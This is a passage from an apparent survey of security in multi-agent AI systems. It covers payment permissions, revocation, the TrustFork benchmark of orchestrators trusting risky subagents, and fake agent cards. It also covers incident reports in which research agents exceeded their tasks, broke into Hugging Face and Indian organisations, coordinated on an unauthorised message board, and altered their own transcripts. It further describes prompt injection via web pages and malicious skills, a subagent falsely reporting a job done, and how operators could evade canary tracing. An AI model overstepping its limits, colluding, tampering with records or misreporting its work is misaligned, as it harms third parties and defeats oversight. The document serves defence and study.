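In a **replay**, somebody reuses a genuine permission or uses it in a different context. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent from the company Salesloft. They used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of organisations, until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens. Tokens tied to a private key would have been useless to the attackers unless they had stolen the key too.

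A payment permission has to specify the purchase it covers, because a private key does not stop the rightful agent from reusing the permission. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a gap in how AP2's software toolkit checks this. The researchers created a closed Payment Mandate that referred to a final checkout other than the expected one. The toolkit accepted the mandate when set to check only the open checkout, but rejected it when they also supplied the expected transaction number. A developer who leaves out that number could accept a payment permission meant for another purchase.

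Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández argue that a proof of authorization should cover the agent, the exact request, the context and the policy that allows it. If the proof omits the agent, another agent can reuse it, and if it omits the request, the same agent can use it for something else. *Provable Authority* proposes a single-use credential that covers one exact payment.

**Permissions that outlive the task.** Zhou and Zhang note that a subagent can keep working after its orchestrator has changed the plan, and that a queued message can go out after the user has withdrawn approval. Better identification does not help, because the agent is still the one that was authorized. Giving the permission an expiry time helps, although for a purchase it is probably better to end the permission when the payment succeeds and keep the expiry time as a fallback.

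**Incomplete revocation.** Cancelling a permission is simple in a single chain, because every agent further down loses it as well. It is harder when agents share subagents. Suppose the travel company's flight agent and hotel agent use the same currency converter, and the traveller cancels only the flight. Cutting off every agent below the flight agent would also stop the converter, which the hotel booking still needs. But if the flight agent has passed work to an outside supplier, a cancellation that covers only the travel company's own systems would not reach the supplier's subagent.

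Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the hand-offs as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it authorises. When someone withdraws a hand-off,

agents that lose authority = agents reachable before − agents reachable after

where an agent is reachable if an unbroken path of valid hand-offs leads to it from the original source of authority. The converter keeps its authority through the hotel agent, and the supplier's subagent loses its own. If the traveller cancels the flight and the hotel together, the system has to remove both hand-offs before it looks for surviving paths. If it considered each cancellation separately, it would find the other path still open both times and leave the converter running.

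Liu and colleagues tested this on 500 recorded runs of LangGraph workflows. About half of the 25 set-ups contained shared agents. Their method let the shared agent continue in all 320 cases where it still had another valid source of authority. Cutting off everything below the cancelled hand-off would have stopped it in every case. The method requires only one surviving path, so it would not suit a task that needs two people's approval. It also does not specify how others learn of a cancellation. An airline that has not yet been told would still accept the supplier's subagent, though a short expiry time limits how long this can continue.

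### Checking an action against what came before

An agent's permissions can each be reasonable but dangerous in combination. A booking agent may need to read the traveller's passport details and to send messages. If a malicious web page hijacks the agent, the agent can send the passport details to a stranger without exceeding either permission.

Muruaga's design therefore keeps each session's history outside the model, where a hijacked agent cannot alter it. A gateway checks every new action against this history and a list of forbidden combinations, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. It also checks that the action fits the declared task and that the chain of agents has not used up its budgets, which can limit irreversible actions as well as money. Each high-impact action needs a single-use approval for that exact action.

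To test the design, Muruaga assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model and inserted a harmful action after the agent's first legitimate one. The tests covered office work, banking, travel and workplace chat:

| Type of attack | Success without the design | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting or destroying things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
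| Changing things, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Most of the attacks that still worked created calendar entries during tasks that already allowed the agent to create them. The gateway also blocked some legitimate work. The share of tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway blocked every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. With the simulated person, the drop was about 10 points in banking and close to zero in travel.

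The results depend heavily on the list of forbidden combinations. In a separate test, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing one combination let 39.9% through. Among 510 attacks that needed only one harmful action, 60.4% still succeeded, because the agent had permission for that action and no earlier step made it suspicious. The history also resets with each session, so an attacker can get past the check by having the agent read the passport details in one session and send them in the next.

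## When a coordinating agent trusts another agent's label

A chain of signed permissions limits what a subagent may do, but the orchestrator first has to choose the subagent. It often chooses from a list that gives each candidate's name, model or maker. These labels may be unverified, and even an accurate label is weak evidence that the subagent will act safely.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much orchestrators rely on such labels. Its benchmark, TrustFork, gives an orchestrator four subagents, one of which has a risky goal.

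### How TrustFork works

Each task is an ordinary computing job with a trap in it, such as a web page with hidden instructions or a malicious skill (an add-on package of instructions and scripts). The orchestrator cannot change files itself, so it has to authorise a subagent to make each change. The risky subagent has a private instruction to ignore the danger, pursue the attacker's aim or seek more control. The other three subagents work for the user and may contradict the risky one.

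The roster can show each subagent's model, its tier (frontier or cheaper) or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family, such as GPT or Kimi. The labels can be true, false or hidden, and changing a label does not change the underlying model. Each of the 30 scenarios has 63 tasks, one for each combination of seven label settings, three risky goals and three rules on how many subagents to consult, for a total of 1,890 tasks.

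Mao and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax as orchestrators. Each model ran in one or more harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to its tools and subagents. All eight ran in OpenCode, four also ran in OpenClaw, and four in Pi. The 16 resulting systems made 30,240 attempts, and the researchers counted as valid only the 27,826 in which the orchestrator consulted the required number of subagents. They planted a risky subagent in every task, so the results cannot show how often orchestrators meet one in practice.

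### Who inspects, who checks and who deletes

In one run, a user asks to free disk space with an installed cache cleaner, whose script contains a command that deletes every directory named "cache". The orchestrator is GLM-5.2. The roster reverses the family labels, so it lists subagent A, which belongs to the GLM family, as an outsider and lists B, C and D as family, although they are outsiders.

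TrustFork tracks four kinds of authority, and this run involves all of them:

- **Scope** is who receives the work. A may only inspect the cleaner, while B gets the job of cleaning up.
- **Verification** is who checks the work. C does this, but only after B has deleted files.
- **Adoption** is whose advice the orchestrator takes. It relies mainly on B's.
- **Execution** is who changes things. B empties one cache and deletes files from several other locations.

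The orchestrator then declares success and leaves the malicious cleaner installed. The false labels may have helped B get the job, but three of the four subagents had the favoured label, so a random choice would probably have picked a subagent with that label too. A was also a weak safeguard, because it read a comment in the script that called the cleanup "actually dangerous" and did not pass on a warning.

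### What changed when the labels changed

A single run cannot separate the effect of a label from chance. Across the eight OpenCode systems, reversing the family labels gave the risky subagent more influence at every stage:

| Share of tasks in which... | True family labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| the orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| the risky subagent received work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
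| the orchestrator adopted its advice | 55.4% | 70.4% |
| its response governed execution | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The first row shows the largest effect, a near tripling, but it is hard to reconcile with the others. An orchestrator cannot adopt advice in 55.4% of tasks if it obtained that advice in only 25.9%, so the rows must measure somewhat different things. The seven-point rise in execution is a more cautious measure of how much the labels mattered.

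Other labels had effects too. When two subagents' model names were swapped, the risky one received work in 79.1% of tasks instead of 64.2%. Reversing their tier labels made the orchestrator consult it first in 33.9% of tasks instead of 12.3%, although execution rose only from 14.6% to 18.5%.

Some of these differences may come from the models behind the subagents rather than from the labels. TrustFork has four ways of choosing those models but uses only one for each combination of settings. In the paper's side-by-side examples, the models change along with the label.

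### Acting on advice that another agent had contradicted

Mao and colleagues say that the risky subagent "captures" authority when the orchestrator adopts its advice or lets it act despite evidence contradicting its response. This happened in 72.0% of contradicted cases, an unweighted average of the 16 systems' rates. The figure excludes runs in which nothing contradicted the risky response. Such runs were common. When orchestrators could consult as few subagents as they liked, 73.2% of OpenCode tasks had no evidence against any response.

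The paper does not give the number of contradicted runs for each system, but it separately reports 760 runs in which authority persisted after contradiction. If those runs are the 72.0%, the figure comes from only about 1,000 contradicted runs, and some systems' rates may come from very few.

The table shows each system's capture rate, followed by its terminal harm, a score from 0 to 100 for how unsafe the final state was:

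| Orchestrator | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 48.6% / 20.5 | – | 55.4% / 17.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 75.1% / 27.6 | – | 53.1% / 23.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92.0% / 12.6 | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% / 13.6 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.0% / 17.9 | 66.7% / 13.4 | – |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.1% / 34.3 | 57.7% / 36.5 | – |
| Minimax-M3 | 77.7% / 17.6 | 48.0% / 16.7 | 65.3% / 20.6 |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 76.0% / 31.3 | 90.9% / 42.0 | 83.1% / 33.2 |

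A system's capture rate is almost no help in predicting its harm score, since the rank correlation between the two over all 16 systems is about 0.04. Mao and colleagues conclude that capture is most common in the least harmful systems. The two Kimi systems fit that conclusion, with the highest capture rates and among the lowest harm scores. But Minimax-M2.5 in OpenClaw has a high capture rate and the highest harm score, and Minimax-M3 in the same harness is fairly low on both.

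Capture did no harm in one Kimi-K3 run. The user wanted to clone an outside code repository, and one subagent found a suspicious installer but still recommended going ahead. The orchestrator treated that response as its main source, but it refused to clone anything and asked the user for an address it could verify. A high capture rate is a sign of poor judgement about sources, but other precautions may still prevent damage.

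An AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored all the runs. Its decisions on capture matched those of human experts in 92.7% of a sample of 96. That is good agreement, but it leaves room for error in the results for a system with few contradicted runs.

### Safer answers that arrived and did not decide

Consulting more subagents had limited benefit. When orchestrators consulted all four and at least one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Orchestrators adopted unsafe advice in 33.5% of such tasks, down from 63.8% when they could choose how many subagents to consult, but the share in which the risk spread fell by only about five percentage points. The extra responses added evidence both for and against the risky one.

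When contradicting evidence led the orchestrator to change course before the first action, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when it changed course afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

Corrections also seemed to work better when they came from a subagent outside the orchestrator's family. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response after 24.0% of corrections from a same-family subagent, compared with 3.3% of corrections from a subagent in another family. However, in the same-family cases the orchestrator had more often consulted the risky subagent first, so its preference may already have been stronger.

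### Labels in debates and grading

Models also respond to labels in experiments that involve no delegation. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models adopted the peers' answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no labels. This rose to 16.7% when the peers were labeled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were labeled as members of another. Even meaningless "blue" and "green" groups had an effect. Calling the peers "safety-aligned" raised the rate to 19.6%, although their answers were no more accurate.

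The effect of sharing a model family was not statistically significant on its own, which makes TrustFork's family results less certain. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the group effects. TrustFork's models are larger and work over many steps, so they may show stronger or weaker effects than these models.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied agents that see each other's answers and may revise their own. When two agents disagree, one can measure how much more often an agent switches to its peer's answer than keeps its own. Choi and colleagues split this gap into two parts:

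gap = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight on "peer" − weight on "self")] / total weight

The first part comes from the agent's assessment of the answers, while the second comes only from the labels and disappears without labels identifying the agent's own answer. On a general-knowledge test, removing the labels cut the gap for the model Qwen-32B from 0.608 to 0.024.

False names can also change how models grade text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude's texts scored 60% under their true label and 18.48% under Gemini's. The effect looks much smaller in *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), where GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts from its own family 0.018 points higher with the family's label than with a rival's.

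But GPT-6.1 Sol also scored its own family's texts 0.338 points higher than expected when they had a neutral label, so hiding the name would not remove this bias. The model may recognise its family's writing style or simply prefer it.

### Hiding the labels, proving them or checking first

Mao and colleagues tested three defences, all with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. The first hides identity: the harness calls the subagents A to D and deletes model, maker, family and tier names from the roster and the replies. The second attests identity: the harness confirms that each subagent runs the model named on a trusted list and shows the orchestrator the result. The third requires a fresh, read-only check before each action that changes anything.

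They scored each defence on eight measures in each of the three harnesses, which makes 24 comparisons with the undefended system:

| Defence | Comparisons improved | Harm, OpenCode | Harm, OpenClaw | Harm, Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide identity | 20 of 24 | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Attest identity | 11 of 24 | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before acting | 14 of 24 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

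Hiding identity labels helped most consistently. The score for failing to notice risks fell by 6.2 to 9.1 points, and orchestrators revised their decisions more readily when new evidence arrived. But terminal harm rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Hiding labels also cannot help if every subagent falls for the same trick. In one run with hidden labels, a web page contained an instruction to delete a file. The subagent that read the page obeyed, and so did the one the orchestrator sent to check the work.

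Attesting identity raised terminal harm in all three harnesses, by 6.5 points in OpenCode but only 0.2 in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues think proof of identity makes the risky subagent's label more persuasive. However, attestation improved six of the eight measures in Pi. The table has no margins of error, and the defences may work differently with other orchestrators.

The forced check worked well in OpenCode and Pi, but in OpenClaw it made six of the eight measures worse. OpenClaw often failed to return the subagents' answers, and a safer response reached the orchestrator in only 20.0% of tasks, compared with 65.6% in OpenCode. The defences also slowed tasks in OpenCode, where the average task took 153 seconds without a defence, 270 with hidden labels and 341 with the forced check.

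### A check in the software and a label in the prompt

A true label can mislead a coordinating agent because it gives information other than what the agent needs. The attestation result may therefore be less of a problem than it seems for anyone who wants agents to verify each other's identity.

In another TrustFork run, a user wanted documentation for a skill that contained malicious instructions. The orchestrator, GPT-5.6-Luna, let a subagent labelled GPT-5.6-Sol edit the files. A subagent labelled Kimi-K3 reviewed the result and warned that the instructions were still active. The orchestrator passed the warning to the GPT-5.6-Sol subagent, which left the instructions in place and reported that the job was done. Verifying that subagent's identity would not have changed the outcome, because its label was accurate.

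An attested label in TrustFork also shows only which model a subagent runs, not who operates the subagent or whose authority it has. The results therefore do not show that verifying the identity of an operator or principal makes agents less safe.

How the result of a check is used also matters. The payment software in the travel case can reject an invalid permission without giving the orchestrator's model any information about the sender. If the software instead adds the word "verified" to the model's prompt, the effect of the check depends on how much weight the model gives that word.

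*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both arrangements on requests such as a $100 expense claim. When the proof of approval was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super still requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The tool that carried out the actions checked the proofs itself and blocked all of these requests. It rejects every invalid proof by design, so this result was guaranteed and safety did not depend on the models' judgement.

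Labels shown to the model had less predictable effects. When a claim was labeled as coming from an authenticated delegate, two models became 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on it if it was false. Their rate of acting on true claims rose by about as much, so the label made them more trusting but no better at telling true claims from false ones. This label combined a proven identity with a grant of authority. In a later experiment where the label conveyed only a proven identity, Claude Sonnet 5 still acted on none of the false claims and Llama still acted on 98.3% of them. Nemotron went from acting on 50.0% of them to none, but it also acted on far fewer true claims.

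The tool would still accept a false claim if an attacker had taken over someone allowed to sign it. Zhu and colleagues measure the protection by the smallest number of signers an attacker would have to take over. That number is one if any manager can approve a claim, and two if two of three managers must approve it, provided the managers keep their keys separate.

### Fake and flattering agent cards

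An orchestrator looking for an outside supplier needs to see some description of the candidates to choose one. A fraudster can copy a supplier's agent card, the file that describes its agent, and change the address where the orchestrator sends work.

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu et al., 2026) offered agents one genuine card and ten altered ones. Averaged over five models, the attack succeeded in 82.0% of travel tasks, 81.6% of healthcare tasks and 82.8% of finance tasks. A model picking at random would choose a fake 10 times out of 11, or 90.9% of the time, so the models were slightly better than chance at spotting the genuine card. Because little distinguishes the cards, it makes more sense for software to check their signatures before the model reads them, if the orchestrator knows which supplier it wants.

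In the second attack that Li and colleagues tried, an agent's card leaves out some of what the agent can do. A signature would not stop this attack, because the card is the agent's own. The surrounding system never detected the hidden functions, and its score on ordinary travel tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682.

An agent can also win work through the wording of its description alone. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) gave 106 flight-booking requests to GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, with a choice of agent cards that included two near-identical ticketing agents. When one had a positive description and the other a negative one, the models chose the positive one about 98% of the time. Few suppliers would describe themselves negatively, but the models still chose the more positive description in 84% of cases when the two were similar in tone. Making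 a description three times longer by repeating it also won 89.6% of the choices. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be less influenced by wording.

Such attempts already exist but seem rare. Of the 310 public cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found, human reviewers judged 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein and included text, written for other agents, saying that Einstein "should be the top recommendation". GPT-5.5 flagged 89.3% of these 28 cards and 5.0% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 45.7% of the harmless cards, which would make it a poor filter.

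The orchestrator is usually trying to determine how well an agent does the job. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) reports a simulated choice among ten agents, three of which exaggerated their quality. Choosing the agent with the highest claimed quality gave an average quality of 0.55, worse than the 0.68 from choosing at random, because an exaggerator won every time. Choosing by independently attested quality gave 0.95.

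The simulation assumes that the attested scores are exactly right, which real tests could not guarantee. Trusting the agents' own claims did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 variations, mostly those where many agents exaggerated by a lot. In a test of ten tasks with real Claude models, choosing by attested quality and choosing at random both scored 9.30 out of 10, while trusting the models' own claims scored 8.90.

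## When nobody can tell whose agent acted

A company attacked by an agent may have nothing to identify it by, not even the possibly false label that an orchestrator sees when it picks a subagent. The company's records show what the agent did, but they usually contain nothing that leads to the session records kept by the agent's operator and the vendor hosting its model. Chocron and colleagues call this the attribution gap.

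Suppose a misconfigured agent checks the airline's fares so often that the website slows down. The airline can block the addresses it uses, but the agent may return from others. The operator could switch it off in a minute, and would probably want to, but the airline doesn't know whom to call. It also doesn't know whom to ask for compensation, and it can't warn other companies because it can't see which other websites the agent is visiting.

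### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is probably the best-documented case. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. Its investigators recovered the actions from logs on a machine the agents had used, then compared them with Hugging Face's records.

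Hugging Face therefore knew in detail what the agents had done, but not whose they were. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company said it did not know which model the agents ran on, or even whether it was a hosted model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

The operator, OpenAI, did not know whose agent had acted either. According to a technical report it published in August, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

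Stolen credentials connected the two investigations. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in its research systems, which they traced to an internal test of its models' hacking ability. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion into its own systems, and had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had been responsible for the intrusion during an internal test.

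OpenAI also let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, and records that an agent can alter are weak evidence of what it did.

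Faster attribution might not have changed much for Hugging Face, which contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, but it could have helped elsewhere. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after its own alert on 19 July, six days after the last action that Hugging Face recovered. The agents had also used other people's accounts on four other services, and on 28 July OpenAI was still notifying the owners of affected services.

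However, knowing who operates an agent does not guarantee that anyone will stop it. On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same kind of test, so the company knew whose agent had acted. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Agent IDs also probably would not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI meant to keep these agents off the internet, so it had no reason to give them IDs for outsiders to check. The agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users, so the company's access records would presumably have pointed to those users first.

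### Breaches in India and Spain

On 15 October 2026 India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, published an advisory after AI developers told it that agents under research and evaluation had gone beyond their assigned tasks and read Indian organisations' business records, including personal data. Unlike Hugging Face, which noticed that somebody had broken in, none of these organisations had detected the access, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert*. It came to light only because the developers carried out internal reviews and reported what they found.

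The agents got in with credentials that the organisations had left exposed, for example in public code repositories. The credentials were valid, which may be one reason nobody noticed. If the organisations' logs had included an agent ID, they could have looked it up afterwards, but it would not have alerted them to the intrusion.

Organisations in this position depend on the operator to notify them promptly and in detail. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion article, suggests that the notice should cover which system the agent reached and when, what kind of data it read, which credential it used, how the operator stopped it, and what evidence the operator has kept. The public knows much less about the Indian cases. As Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* points out, CERT-In did not name the developers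 or the organisations, or say how many organisations or records the agents had reached.

The advisory also covers criminals, who have no reason to report themselves. CERT-In found through its own investigations that they were using freely available agent tools against Indian organisations. Attackers were doing damage within a few hours of breaking in, where it had once taken days, and victims who fixed only some of their weaknesses were attacked again within days. Mint's *India issues first ever AI agent cyber-attack warning* reports that the agency did not identify any criminal group.

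In September, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, described a similar case in *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*. It was the agency's first notice of a personal data breach that somebody carried out with an AI agent. The agent searched for weaknesses in generic files and logged in. It then found a vulnerability in the application on its own, which let it change personal data and read invoices. The AEPD cautions that this account comes from the affected organisation, that the agency still has to analyse it, and that one notice does not establish a trend.

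Infobae's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos analiza un posible ataque ejecutado* (2026) adds that a person chose the target and launched the agent. The agency has not publicly identified that person and describes the model only as well known. Even the model's name would not narrow the search much if many customers use it. But if a vendor hosts the model, the vendor's logs should contain the account that the agent used, though someone would still have to find the right session.

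### Tracing an agent through what it reads

Chocron and colleagues propose finding that session with a canary, a distinctive piece of text placed where the agent will read it. An agent normally passes what it reads to its model, so the same text should appear in the vendor's logs.

Suppose an agent posing as the airline messages the traveller to ask for their card details. The tracing would go as follows:

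1. The traveller reports the messages to an authority, such as the police or the messaging platform's abuse team.
2. The authority takes over the traveller's side of the conversation and replies with a message that contains a made-up booking code.
3. It notes when the agent read the message. It then sends the code, and a short time window around that moment, to every participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches its own logs for model inputs that contained the code during that window.
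5. A vendor that finds a match can see which account ran the session. It can warn or suspend the customer, or give the result to the authority for an investigation.

No party gets the whole picture:

| Party | What it learns | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether a vendor has a match, and possibly which account | Other customers' sessions |
| Vendor with a match | Which of its accounts ran the agent | Anything the agent did that never reached the model |
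| Vendor without a match | The code and the time window | Who runs the agent |
| Operator | Nothing until somebody acts on the result | The tracing request |

This is harder if the authority cannot contact the agent. The authority then has to guess where the agent will go next, such as another computer on the network, and leave the code there with a trigger that records when the agent reads it. If the guess is wrong, the search finds nothing, but nobody is falsely accused.

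Chocron and colleagues also allow any long piece of text that the agent read to serve as the code, as long as no other session in the time window contains it. A website that already shows each visitor a unique reference number might therefore be able to trace an agent after the event, if the vendor still has the logs.

Hugging Face could perhaps have used this method even though it did not know which vendor to ask, because the authority sends its request to all of them. Hugging Face would have needed to leave a code in a file that the agents were likely to read, and OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions. Nobody has tried the method in a real incident of this kind.

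Chocron and colleagues tested the method on artificial conversations, real web pages and a set of hacking challenges. When the operator did not interfere, the search found every code that had reached the model in the conversations and challenges. The main difficulty was getting codes to the model, because many agents strip or summarise a web page before passing it on. Codes in visible text and file names survived this better than codes in hidden parts of the page.

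### Operators who resist tracing

A hostile operator can easily destroy a code by adding a program that rewords everything before it reaches the vendor's model. For such operators, Chocron and colleagues replace the code with features of meaning or style, such as an angry tone or a particular page layout, which are more likely to survive rewording. The vendor uses a classifier to detect these features.

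Plenty of innocent conversations have an angry customer in them, so one feature isn't enough. The authority secretly picks *k* features from a list of *n* and works them into what the agent reads. The vendor counts a session as a match if

number of secret features found ≥ m

The list for conversations had 30 features, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five. If the vendor requires three matches, the operator has to remove at least three of the secret five to escape. An operator who doesn't know which five the authority chose would have to remove 28 of the 30 to be certain.

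Chocron and colleagues tested this against an operator who rewords everything and against one who also knows the list and replaces every listed feature. The middle three columns show how often the vendor still found the right session, with five secret features:

| Setting | Matches required | No resistance | Rewording | Replacing listed features | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
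| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rewording had little effect except in conversations. An operator who knew the list escaped in about four out of five conversations, but web pages were much harder to clean because a page's headings, menus and text all repeat its purpose.

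Adding more secret features makes sessions easier to trace, and removing those features can make the agent less useful to an attacker. With nine features in each conversation, the vendor still found 84.7% of sessions after replacement. The replacement roughly doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers, which a scammer may need. In separate hacking tests with six features, replacement cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% of challenges. The agent had solved 46% without any added features, so adding them also seems to have lowered its success rate.

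An operator who also knows how many features the authority chose and how many matches the vendor requires can have the agent abandon every session that contains enough listed features to count as a match, whether or not they are the secret ones. This prevents tracing, but the agent also loses a lot of ordinary work. At the stricter settings that Chocron and colleagues report, it would drop 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of web pages and 42.7% of hacking sessions. Losing that many conversations would make a customer-service agent useless, but a scammer who can start conversations for almost nothing might just start six times as many to make up for the loss.

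False matches may be a bigger practical problem than evasion. If 100,000 unmarked conversations take place during the time window, a 1.5% false-match rate produces 1,500 false matches alongside the real one. A stricter test that requires six of nine features to match reduces that to 200, but finds the right session only 79.0% of the time. If the agent keeps talking, the authority could repeat the test with a new combination. At the 1.5% rate, about 23 of the 100,000 would match both times if the errors in the two rounds were independent. The errors probably aren't fully independent, because a long, varied conversation is likely to match more often than a short one.

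Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the output as a ranked list for people to review, not as proof. Their figures also have weaknesses. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more data. The error rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions.

The method does not work on an operator who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, because no vendor has a log. Chocron and colleagues leave this case out and argue that serious attackers still tend to use hosted models. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about thirty targets, and a lone attacker who combined Claude Code with GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government bodies. These examples show that some capable attackers accept the risk of using a vendor, but not how many avoid one, because vendors are most likely to catch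 the attackers who use their models. CERT-In's findings do not show how many avoid vendors either, since freely available attack tools can run on hosted or open-weight models.

### Links from an agent to its creator

Under Chan, Kolt and colleagues' proposal, an investigator could follow the links in agent IDs from a subagent to the orchestrator that started it, and then to the operator.

The airline could check such an ID before dealing with the agent, whereas a canary helps only after somebody becomes suspicious. The links also cover agents that run on the operator's own machines, if the operator takes part, and they can cross company boundaries. If an outside supplier's search subagent overloads the airline's website, a canary would lead to the account that pays for the subagent's model, which is probably the supplier's. A link to the subagent's creator could lead on to the travel company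 that ordered the search.

The links would also help stop a group of agents. If the travel company finds that its orchestrator has been following a malicious web page's instructions, it can also look up and stop every subagent the orchestrator started. With a canary, the vendor could find other sessions on the same account, but not subagents that run on another vendor's model.

However, an agent can take instructions from an agent that did not create it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's tests started the agents, but one agent then became a coordinator and gave hundreds of assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Links from each agent to its creator would have led back to OpenAI, which is enough to establish who was responsible, but they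 would not have shown which agent was directing the others. To identify it, investigators need a record of who gave each instruction, such as the signed chains of delegation that some payment and permission systems use.

The two methods also need cooperation from different people. Canaries need a vendor to search its logs but no help from the operator, and they identify nobody until there is a complaint, so they intrude less on privacy than a permanent ID. Creation links need every operator in the chain to record them honestly, because the trail ends wherever an operator leaves one out.

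### Agents without a known operator

Some researchers worry about what happens when there are large numbers of harmful agents and nobody knows whom to ask to stop them. The victims may be unable to identify an agent's operator, or the agent may keep itself going with nobody running it any more.

The first has already happened. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the intrusion into its systems until 20 July, and neither the Spanish agency nor CERT-In has publicly identified the people behind the deliberate attacks they describe. These attacks can be large. Eurasia Review cites a September report by the security firm GreyNoise on an AI-run campaign that compromised at least 440 installations of a printing program at 395 organisations in 48 countries. As far as anyone knows, a human attacker directed that campaign too.

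The claim that there will be more such incidents than investigators can handle is a projection. Chocron and colleagues support it with the growing backlog of software vulnerabilities and a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications would include specialised agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. The forecast suggests that there will be many more agents, but not how many will cause harm or how many of those will be hard to trace. A count of incidents in which investigators looked for an operator and found none would be better evidence.

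The second situation is more speculative. None of the cases above involved an agent that kept running after its operator tried to shut it down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's computers, and their activity fell sharply when many of their test runs ended. To keep running without an operator, an agent would need computers to run on, and either its own copy of a model or a way to keep paying to use one.

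Even so, OpenAI took some time to stop a known group of agents. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. It then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Agents can also leave behind material that other agents use later. On 19 July, agents in a different test found signing keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems.

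A vendor or cloud company can cut off an agent without knowing who operates it, because it only needs to find the account, even if that account was opened under a false name. This makes unknown operators a less serious problem, at least for agents that rely on hosted models or rented machines. But the operator can open another account, or may already have many, as in a Sybil attack. An agent that runs an open-weight model on hijacked computers would be harder to stop, because its victims would have to trace each machine and persuade the machine's owner to act.

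Voluntary IDs would not help much against a hostile operator, who can leave the ID off, copy someone else's or have the agent log in as a person. Services could put some pressure on operators by refusing agents without IDs. That might work for an agent that wants to buy a ticket, since it needs the airline's consent. It would not stop an agent that breaks in, or one that logs in with a working password, as the agents in India did.

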